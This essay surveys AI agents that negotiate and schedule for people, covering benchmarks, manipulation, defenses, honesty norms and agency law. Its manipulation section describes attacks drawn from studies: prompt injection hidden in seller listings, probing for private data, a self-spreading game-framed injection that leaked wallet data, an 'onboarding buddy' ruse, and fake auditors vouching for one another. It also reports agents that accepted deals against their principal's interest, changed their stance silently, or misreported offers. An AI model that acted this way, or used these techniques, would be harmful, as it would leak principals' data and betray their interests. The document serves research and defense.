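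*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies. One is to give everyone a basic agent, and the other is to certify agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents by ability could work among strangers in a large market, but it is less useful for a meeting, because Ana can't replace Ben with someone whose agent is as good as hers. The paper says an easy solution is unlikely, but also that agents could reduce online platforms' power over their users. People with mediocre agents might then still be better off than they are today.

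### What a veto protects

Someone whose agent bargains badly may still be able to reject a bad deal. Research on how language models handle this power began with *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023). Six parties negotiate over a construction project with five open issues and 720 possible packages. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. One party leads the project and makes the final proposal, and another funds it and holds a veto. A package passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including those two.

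GPT-4 succeeded in 81% of games and GPT-3.5 in 20%. With GPT-3.5 as the leader and GPT-4 in every other role, the success rate was 50%, so one weaker agent in the leader's role hurt the whole group's performance. The success rate was 27% when the leader was greedy.

But the veto holder in this game doesn't decide anything, because the software counts a yes whenever a package meets a party's minimum, as García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*. They also had GPT-4o Mini play the leader without contact with the other agents. It found an acceptable package in eight or nine out of ten games, compared with eight out of ten when all six agents negotiated. The leader could infer most of what it needed to know from names such as "Environmental League", so the game mainly tests whether a model can guess a workable compromise.

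Agents cast real votes in a newer game by Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*. Five parties negotiate, a deal needs four votes, and one party secretly wants the talks to fail. It can't block a deal alone, but it needs only one other party to vote no. Every game has at least one deal that is acceptable to the four honest parties. The researchers tested some models both with and without a reasoning step before they answered:

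| Model | Games that ended in a deal | Deals in which a party accepted less than its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |

Without reasoning, both models often reached agreement because a party voted for a deal that was worse for it than walking away. A test that counts only completed deals therefore scores both models lower when they use reasoning.

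The same parties played 20 games in a row, and in some versions the agents rated how far they trusted one another after each game. By the fifth game, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the blocker the lowest rating in at least 82.5% of assessments. The ratings alone didn't significantly increase the number of deals. Grok's agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the agents also received instructions on how to use the ratings. Some honest agents had correctly identified the blocker but rejected acceptable deals because they assumed its no vote would defeat them, even though the other parties could outvote it.

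Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, gave every party a veto. In each game, one of three representatives requests a plan, another makes the only offer, and all three vote. A single no leaves everyone with a fallback payoff. One game had these payoffs:

| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
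| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The requesting party vetoed the offer because it would have lost 9 points by accepting. The proposer therefore got 41 points for its own side. It probably would have got 57 if it had offered the other compromise.

In 60 games with one Qwen model, the requesting party always asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but the proposer offered one only six times. When the proposer was also shown how many parties would gain from each plan, it offered one 31 times. That is still only about as often as random choice would have, since two of the four plans benefited everyone.

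The voters were much more reliable. Across both versions, they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the requesting party vetoed all 83 that would have harmed it. In an earlier test with GPT-4.1 that had no veto, majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers in games with conflicting interests, and all 15 left one party worse off.

A veto can protect a principal from a loss even when the agent bargains poorly, but it can't produce a better offer. Ali notes that all 60 games would have had a mutually beneficial offer if the requested plan had simply gone to a vote. In scheduling, an agent that vetoes a slot can similarly counter with a better one if it gets to make the next proposal.

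## Manipulation by other agents and defenses against it

A veto helps Ana only if her agent knows when to use it, and much of what her agent knows comes from the other agents. Suppose Ben's agent writes that Chloe has already accepted Tuesday morning, that the restaurant will release the table in ten minutes, and that it would help to know why Ana can't do Tuesday afternoon. The message may be true and useful, or it may combine a lie about Chloe, a false deadline and an attempt to find out where Ana is going. Ana's agent can't tell which from the wording, and it can't ignore the message because it needs to know which slots are left.

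*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tests whether an assistant can resist attacks hidden in otherwise normal conversations. The assistant plans a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package with a company's agent, which includes one of 864 attacks in the conversation. For example, a real-estate agent asks about the buyer's retirement plans, supposedly to find a suitable home. Attempts to extract private facts succeeded 37% to 88% of the time, depending on which of seven models was used as the assistant. Attempts to make the assistant act against its user's wishes succeeded 2% to 60% of the time.

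Manipulation takes several forms, which call for different defenses:

- Persuasion gives the agent bad reasons for a choice, such as false urgency, claimed authority or social proof (the claim that many others have already agreed).
- Probing draws out private facts, often through a series of questions that each sound relevant.
- Prompt injection gets the model to obey a message instead of weighing it.
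- False messages on a shared channel mislead several agents at once, sometimes under another agent's name.

### Sellers that manipulate buyers

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market in which assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) filled it with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or contractors. Some businesses added fake awards, false claims of popularity or frightening claims about competitors to their descriptions. Others added a mild or strong prompt injection.

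Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all five attacks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulative business.

All the models also favored the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely choosing the third. (Microsoft later put the figure at up to 93%.) A seller can therefore gain an advantage without deception by answering before its competitors. Ordinary software could hold all offers until a set time and then show them together. This would probably help, because the order of businesses in a list of search results had little effect on the stronger models' choices, but the customer would have to wait.

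### False messages on a shared board

*Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on group scheduling. Ten agents arrange meetings by posting on shared message boards, each open to two or more of them. The researchers model this as a distributed constraint optimization problem (DCOP) in which agents receive their constraints as text. Each meeting has an owner, whose agent picks one of ten one-hour slots. The joint score runs from 0 for the worst possible schedule to 100 for the best, and depends on which slots the attendees prefer and which meetings matter most to them.

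| Attack | Average joint score |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8 |
| One hostile agent in the group | 81.7 |
| One false message from outside | 80.8 |
| Two false messages | 80.6 |
| Three false messages | 79.1 |

Scores varied by 5 to 10 points between runs, and Nakamura and colleagues don't consider the declines significant. They also write that one hostile agent is enough to misalign the whole system, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.1 points.

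The joint score can miss the harm that matters most to a principal, though. If a hostile agent moves a meeting so that Ben gains 5 points and Ana loses 5, the total stays the same. A test of manipulation should therefore also report each person's loss.

The other attacks in Terrarium worked every time. An agent that had learned private information from another agent gave it to the next agent that asked, despite an instruction to keep it secret. Flooding the agents with more text than the model's context window could hold caused errors in all 30 runs. These results come from one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and larger models may be better at keeping information private. Limits on the length and number of messages would stop most flooding with any model.

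### Attacks that spread

An attacker can also use one agent to reach others. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, post on a forum, exchange messages, trade and schedule meetings. In one test, the attacker sent one agent a message, framed as a game, with instructions to disclose private data about its principal's wallet and pass the instructions on. All six agents in the test group received the message and disclosed the data. The message circulated for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, billed to the victims' principals.

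In another test, the attacker told an agent that it was a second agent's "onboarding buddy" and should report back on how the second agent was set up. The first agent wrote its own friendly questions and within five messages had obtained the medical schedule, pharmacy and disability accommodation of the second agent's principal, which it relayed to the attacker. A filter that checked the second agent's incoming messages for the attacker's wording would have found nothing, because the first agent never passed that wording on.

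Checking with others didn't always protect agents either. Three fake accounts with official-sounding names contacted agents about an invented audit and vouched for one another. Many agents took this as confirmation and disclosed details of their private conversations. Others refused, one of them because "a chorus is not a credential." Resistance could spread too. After one agent wrote a popular post about privacy, others echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

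These case studies show that such attacks can work, but not how often they do. Microsoft contrasts Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was nearly immune in the marketplace, with GPT-5, which struggled in the network. Both the model and the setting differ, so the comparison can't establish that agents that are safe in a two-way conversation become vulnerable in a network.

Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, published similar warnings in December 2026. In *When Agents Meet*, Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe 4,400 simulations in which one or two agents tried to change a network's opinions, and write that a single persuader "shifted entire networks." The research paper, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), reports more modest results. With one persuader, 69% to 83% of the other agents moved noticeably toward its view in the sparser networks, but only 22%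 to 52% did in the densest. When a second persuader argued the opposite, opinions ended up much closer to what the model would have said without any discussion. The agents were debating policy statements, so none had a principal who would lose money if the agent gave in.

Agents changed their answers but almost never said so, acknowledging a change of mind in fewer than 0.2% of messages. Ana may therefore not be able to tell from the conversation that Ben's agent has persuaded hers, and she would do better to compare her agent's decision with the preferences she gave it.

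Venkit and colleagues also found that adding product photos or social media posts made sales pitches about 17% more persuasive than text alone. They call product imagery "a powerful commercial lever," but also warn about manipulation. Salesforce has an interest in both points, since its customers want agents that sell, as well as safeguards for the agents they deploy.

### Limiting the data and the language

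The best measurements of defenses come from *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025), which tested them against the ConVerse attacks. One defense limits the data an agent can reach. *AirGapAgent* (2024) proposes choosing this data based only on the user's task, before any contact with the counterparty, so that the counterparty can't influence the choice. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested a version that passes on each item in full or not at all. With GPT-5 planning trips, 67.3% of attempts to extract private facts still succeeded, largely because the same email or record often contains both what the task needs and what the user would rather hide.

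Their own system has a separate model make the data less precise before the assistant sees it. A home address becomes "the Paris area," and an age becomes "adult." In Ana's case, the flight would become "unavailable on Tuesday afternoon." The separate model never reads the counterparty's messages, so the counterparty can't persuade it to reveal more. The drawback is that Ana's agent can't use details it doesn't receive, so it wouldn't offer to change her flight even if she could easily do so.

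A second filter turns the counterparty's free text into a fixed format:

1. A model converts the message into fields such as dates, prices and room types.
2. An ordinary program deletes any field that isn't on the permitted list and any value of the wrong type.
3. The program replaces names with labels such as "hotel_3," so that an instruction hidden in a hotel's name never reaches the assistant.

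Here are the results for GPT-5 in travel planning. The last column gives the share of the user's requirements that the plan covered during the privacy attacks.

| Filters | Successful privacy attacks | Successful manipulation | Requirements covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Less precise data | 29.3% | 30.8% | 98.8% |
| Fixed format | 20.7% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% | 95.6% |

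The fixed format also protects private facts, because it removes most of the counterparty's questions and the excuses for asking them. Across all three kinds of task, the two filters together cut the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 84.7% to 10.2% and of manipulation from 60.4% to 3.4%. Plans usually got slightly better ratings with the filters, perhaps because the assistant had less irrelevant text to read. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro covered less of what its travelers wanted with the filters (86.7% instead of 90.5%), although the margins of error overlap.

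These scores probably understate how much useful information the filters block. Travel, housing and insurance requests fit into a form, but Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that open-ended work doesn't. Even in scheduling, a form with slots and costs can't record that someone will come only if a friend does. The designer can add a field for that condition, but a free-text field would let manipulation back in.

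A form also accepts false information in the right format, such as Ben's false veto or an invented hotel rating. About three quarters of the remaining manipulation steered the user toward unsuitable choices, mostly insurance products or extras that passed as ordinary offers. The filter may even make a lie more convincing by removing pushy language that could have made the assistant suspicious.

The protection figures may also be somewhat optimistic, because a model wrote the filters' rules after studying conversations from the same benchmark. The rules worked almost as well for users it hadn't studied (9.1% of privacy attacks succeeded, compared with 6.4% for those it had), but an attacker who knew the format could concentrate on lies that fit it.

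### Checking messages, identities and decisions

Abdelnabi and colleagues argue against relying on a filter on outgoing messages to protect secrets, because it would check text that the counterparty has already influenced, though they didn't measure this effect. Filters can still be worth having, since they cut leaks to 4% or less in Duddu and He's system when combined with training. But a strict filter would also stop Ana's agent from mentioning her flight when the explanation would persuade Ben to move, and a lenient one would miss secrets that others can piece together from harmless details.

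Verified identity helps agents check claims about other people. Chloe's agent can digitally sign a statement that she accepts Tuesday morning for this meeting, and Ana's agent can check the signature instead of taking Ben's word for it. However, a signature doesn't prove authority, so Ben's agent may be genuine and still have no right to ask about Ana's wallet. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, points out that a message's origin, purpose and authority can be lost when an agent summarizes it or passes it on. An agent that sends a summary therefore has to include the signed original.

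Microsoft Research recommends checking that supposedly separate agents are independent, but hasn't measured how much this helps. If every account had to belong to a verified person, such checks would probably have exposed the three fake auditors. They wouldn't have stopped the message that spread through six agents, because every agent that forwarded it was genuine. Limiting how often agents can forward a message would have helped more there, but it would also slow down legitimate changes of plan.

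If Ana's agent accepted only signed statements, it would lose useful secondhand information, such as the availability that CalBench agents often passed on for one another. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to use unsigned claims to guide its search, but ask for a signature before committing. It can then propose Tuesday morning because Ben's agent says Chloe is free, and wait for Chloe's own agent to sign before booking it.

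The last defense is to ask the principal for approval. Bansal and colleagues suggest leaving high-stakes decisions to people, but didn't test how many bad purchases this would prevent. Confirmation delays good deals as well as bad ones, and a principal who gets too many requests will approve them without reading. An attacker can also reach the principal through the agent. In Microsoft's network, some agents forwarded fabricated security alerts to their own principals. A confirmation screen should therefore come from ordinary software and show the actual price, recipient and data, not the agent's description of them.

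### Whether the model has to judge

Hylak argues that fixed permissions won't be enough once agents talk to each other. Such permissions don't distinguish a roommate's question about dish soap from a prying one, and constant permission requests will lead people to switch the protection off. He expects security to depend increasingly on models that understand social norms, such as keeping quiet about a surprise party.

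He is right that deciding what is appropriate takes judgment, which a list of accounts and files can't provide. But the model that judges can be separate from the one that reads the counterparty's arguments. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' system, a model wrote rules in advance that let allergy information through for a trip and blocked it for a house purchase. These rules follow the idea that privacy depends on context, and the counterparty's arguments can't change them. The roommate's question could likewise become a form with a product and a date range, which a separate program answers with yes or no.

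No set of rules will cover every situation, so the agent will still need judgment. Most of the tests date from 2025, and current models may well have better judgment than the ones tested. Even so, greater ability isn't a reliable safeguard, since the more capable models in ConVerse completed their tasks better but also leaked more information.

Fixed limits are most useful where a mistake would be serious. Hylak's own example is a Meta support assistant that would send the password reset for any account to an address the requester supplied. Software that looked up the account's address itself would have prevented this without any need for social skill. He also wants an agent that knows about someone's therapy to be unable to message a coworker, which is another fixed limit.

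## What an agent owes the other parties

Ana's agent has to guard against manipulation by Ben's agent, but Ben's agent also has to decide how to treat Ana. Ben's cost is 1 on Tuesday morning and 4 on Monday afternoon, while Ana and Chloe would both be better off on Monday. To steer the group toward Tuesday, Ben's agent could:

- stay silent about his costs
- say only that Monday afternoon is inconvenient
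- say falsely that Monday afternoon is impossible
- invent another appointment, such as a visit to the dentist, to explain why he can't come.

Ben has an obvious incentive to want the last two. It is less obvious whether his agent should do them for him.

### Duties to the principal

Under the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of US agency law, a human agent must work with reasonable care and skill, put the principal's interests first, keep the principal's information confidential and obey lawful instructions. Software has no legal duties of its own, so for an AI agent these are standards for its designers.

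Care includes competence. In the Swedish news report *AI ska förhandla din lön*, Colliander (2026) writes that Anthropic's Project Swap researchers compared agents with American stockbrokers, who must pass licensing exams and seek the best available price. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether they have understood their clients.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives an example of confidentiality in which a user mentions her pregnancy to ChatGPT and, in a different conversation, asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The message should leave out the pregnancy, as Loupia (2026) explains in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. Ben's agent should treat his hospital appointment the same way.

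The clearest limit on an agent's obedience is other people's interests. An agent has no duty to obey an instruction to defraud a buyer, for example. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others. Ben's agent needs some other standard, because no such code covers arranging dinner and a false veto among friends is almost never illegal.

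### Honesty toward everyone

On the strictest view, an agent may keep quiet but may never deceive anyone. The best argument for this view comes from Askell and Carlsmith, who write that Claude deals with so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game," where a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in Claude across all the others.

Suppose people are actually busy for 25 of every 100 slots that others propose, and a popular model falsely vetoes a tenth of the remaining 75. About 23% of its vetoes are then false. If it falsely vetoes a third of the 75, half of its vetoes are false. Once people learn this, they will question every veto from that model, including those made for honest users. A person who lies mostly damages their own reputation, but an agent that lies for Ben also damages the credibility of strangers who use the same model.

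The main objection to requiring honesty is that an honest agent may lose to one that bluffs, leaving its principal worse off. This loss is limited because an honest agent doesn't have to volunteer anything. It can propose Tuesday morning first and decline to discuss costs. In a sale, it can offer $70 when its principal would pay $100, since an offer isn't a claim about the buyer's limit.

Direct questions are harder. If Ana's agent asks whether Ben could make Monday afternoon if he had to, and Ben's agent declines to answer only when the truth is yes, its refusal reveals that he could. It has to decline just as often when the truth is no, even when saying no would help Ben. Ben can also falsely tell his agent that Monday afternoon is impossible, and an honest agent will then pass on the lie in good faith.

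### Bluffing by convention

In 1968, Albert Carr argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that bluffing in business is like bluffing in poker, where everyone knows the rules and so nobody has a right to complain. A buyer says that $80 is all she can pay, the seller doesn't quite believe her, and they settle on $90. This is the best case for bluffing, because a statement that both sides discount misleads neither of them.

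But the argument works only if the listener knows about the convention. Ana and Chloe don't expect bluffing when they arrange a dinner, and their software may not allow for it either. In SD-MAP, the scheduling protocol with yes-or-no answers, a reply of IMPOSSIBLE removes the slot. If people did start to discount vetoes, they would also doubt Ben when he really has to be at the hospital.

### Counting everyone's costs

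An agent could also give some weight to how its choices affect the others. Suppose Ben's agent counts each point of Ana's and Chloe's costs as w points of his own. Monday afternoon then has a weighted cost of 4 + 3w and Tuesday morning 1 + 8w, so the agent prefers Monday if w is above 0.6. With w = 1, it follows the same rule as the trusted planner.

The argument for this is that Ben will sometimes be in Ana's position. Choosing Monday saves the group 2 points, so if each friend is equally likely to be the one who gives way, each gains two thirds of a point on average per meeting like this one.

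However, Ben asked for a representative, not a mediator. His agent would give up 3 of his points to save the others 5, and he might never find out. Ana could also exploit such an agent by exaggerating how much she would lose. Concern for the total doesn't rule out lying either, because it would permit any lie that made the group better off.

Project Swap provides some evidence of how much a principal loses when their agent is considerate. Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to make sure everyone got a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a book trade can please both sides. When Ben's gain is Ana's loss, he probably loses more by having a considerate agent.

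The three positions judge the four acts as follows:

| What Ben's agent does | Honesty toward everyone | Bargaining convention | Weight on the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent about his costs | Allowed | Allowed | Usually wrong, because the group needs them |
| Says only "inconvenient" | Allowed, if it doesn't suggest more than is true | Allowed | Better to say how inconvenient |
| Falsely says "impossible" | Wrong | Depends on the wording | Wrong here, because the total rises from 7 to 9 |
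| Invents an appointment | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong here, for the same reason |

Honesty seems the best minimum standard for an agent, because people who use the same model share the damage from its lies. How much to give up for others is a more personal choice. Ben could reasonably set a high w for his friends and zero for a car dealer.

### The American lawyers' rule

Lawyers have the most developed rule on this. Under Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states adopt in their own versions, a lawyer may not knowingly make "a false statement of material fact or law to a third person." A lawyer must also disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality forbids it. Otherwise, lawyers generally don't have to volunteer facts to the other side, although a half-truth can count as a false statement.

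The official comment makes an exception for bargaining. By convention, statements about the value of what is for sale, or about what settlement a client would accept, ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. A lawyer whose client would take $50,000 can therefore usually say that the client won't take less than $80,000. Other lies are still prohibited. For example, a 2006 opinion from the association's ethics committee says that an employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee while knowing that it would cost $20.

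Under this rule, Ben's agent could stay silent or call Monday afternoon inconvenient, but it couldn't invent a dentist appointment. The rule is most lenient about the lies that are hardest to check. "Ben won't accept Monday afternoon" may pass as a bluff because it describes what he would settle for, while "Ben can't come on Monday afternoon" is a false statement about his calendar. Reporting his inconvenience as 7 instead of 4 would probably pass too, because it is closer to a statement of value than to a statement of a benefit's price.

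Scheduling protocols usually use the same veto for "can't" and "won't." A designer who wanted to apply the lawyers' rule would need a separate message for each.

The ban on false facts can easily be applied to software that negotiates with thousands of people. It may even be easier to enforce there, because a log can record that the agent had Ben's empty calendar open when it claimed he was busy. The exception for bluffing doesn't transfer well, because it relies on conventions that lawyers learn and expect each other to follow. An agent may be dealing with a teenager selling a bicycle or with a program that takes every word literally. Lawyers who go too far can also lose the right to practice. And a lawyer's bluff affects one case, while a developer who permits bluffing sets a policy for every user.

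The exception would make more sense if both sides agreed to it in advance. Two companies could let their agents bluff about price while requiring them to tell the truth about everything else.

### What developers have written down

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation scenario" without representing that party's interests. Claude should also be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return, and may treat agents that act in bad faith with suspicion. If Ana's agent is suspicious of Ben's agent, it has reason to check what Ben's agent tells it, but it shouldn't lie in return, because the constitution says Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with."

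They do exempt performative statements, which both parties know aren't sincere, such as arguments in a persuasive essay. It is a stretch to count a buyer's bluff about a "final offer" as performative, because the bluff helps the buyer only if the seller thinks it might be true.

The honesty rules cover only what Claude itself asserts. If Ben asks for help writing a false excuse that he will send himself, Claude is supposed to decide whether to help by weighing the possible harm. Claude could therefore help Ben write a message to Ana that it would refuse to send her as his agent.

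OpenAI's current Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026, is organized around five values, including honesty and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes "attending to the circumstances of those affected" and following relevant social and professional norms. This value covers more people than Anthropic's passage on negotiation, since a meeting can affect people who never join the conversation. It is also less definite about bluffing, because norms vary between lawyers, who partly permit it, and friends, who mostly don't.

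In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and found that its highest-level rules, which users can't override, now put more emphasis on the risk of "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws." That could protect Ana if Ben's agent learns about her flight. Under a new note, the model may not get around a prohibition by delegating, so Ben's agent couldn't have a subagent do what it isn't allowed to do itself. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. A false veto between friends would be a good hard case to add.

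Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described. In *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes OpenAI's caution that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec."

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for people. According to Colliander's account of that report, two people with knowledge of the talks said the company was interested in how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. The uses range from haggling over goods to asking for a higher salary. A person close to the company mentioned further questions, such as how often an agent should check in with its principal and how suspicious it can be of other agents without becoming "paranoid." Anthropic declined to comment, so it isn't clear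 what advice the firms gave or whether the company will follow it.

The same person described the idea of having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney.

### Who is bound when an agent goes too far

Suppose Ben lets his agent pay a deposit of up to $50 for the friends' dinner, and it agrees to a nonrefundable $200. If the agent were human, the answer would depend on its authority:

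- Actual authority is what Ben's words and actions lead the agent to reasonably believe he wants. His agent had it only up to $50.
- Apparent authority depends on what Ben has led the restaurant to believe. If he has paid $200 deposits through the same agent before, the restaurant can probably hold him to this one. The agent's own assurance that it has permission isn't enough.
- If the agent had neither, Ben can still bind himself by approving the deal afterward, for example by turning up for dinner when he knows about the deposit.

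If Ben isn't bound, the restaurant can usually claim its losses from a human agent who wrongly said they had authority, but a program has no money and can't be sued. The restaurant might try the developer instead, but the developer's terms of service probably disclaim responsibility.

The other approach is to treat the program as Ben's tool. The 2006 restatement does this, even for programs that malfunction in ways nobody foresaw. Ben would then generally owe the $200, much as if he had typed the wrong figure himself, unless the restaurant knew or should have known that something was wrong. The two approaches give the same result when the agent follows its instructions but can differ when it exceeds them.

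*Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, a legal trade press article about Project Deal, warns that agent trading is closer to reality than the legal sector is ready for. But the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, already allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviews the terms. The drafters reasoned that the intention to make a contract comes from programming and using the machine.

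In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 case in Singapore, trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court upheld the trades after asking what the programmer had known and intended when writing the software. That reasoning suits a program with fixed prices better than one that comes up with its own terms, because with a language model there may be no programmer who thought about a particular term, such as a restaurant deposit.

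A 2024 model law from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, covers such surprises. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the restaurant couldn't rely on the deposit if Ben had no reason to expect it and the restaurant knew or should have known this. The model law applies only in countries that enact it.

The person or company an agent represents may be liable for its false statements. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Courts may be less strict with a private person whose agent makes something up, especially if that person never wanted it to lie. Fraud normally requires someone to know that a statement is false, and it is unsettled whose knowledge counts when only the model had access to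 the facts.

### Records for a later dispute

A signed mandate would help Ben show what he had authorized, but a limit that the restaurant never saw won't necessarily protect him from its claim. Showing the limit in advance would protect him, though in a sale it would also reveal the most he can pay. A separate program could instead check each offer against the private limit and sign only those within it. The seller would then know that an $80 offer is binding without learning whether Ben would go to $100.

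In Project Deal, Anthropic turned each employee's interview into a custom prompt with prices and instructions for their agent. Such a prompt is useful evidence of what the agent was told, but the model that conducted the interview may have misunderstood the principal. The prompt is better evidence of what the principal wanted if the principal has read and approved it.

The record should also include the calendar entries and instructions the agent had when it acted, and the other side's original messages, since agents sometimes misreport offers to their own users. These sources are more reliable than an explanation the model writes afterward. If Ana later learns that Monday afternoon was free, the record can show whether Ben ordered the false veto, whether he misled his agent, or whether his agent lied without being asked. But in a legal dispute the other side may be able to demand the record,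 and Ben's includes his hospital appointment. His agent should therefore store private reasons separately from offers and authorizations, and delete the reasons sooner.
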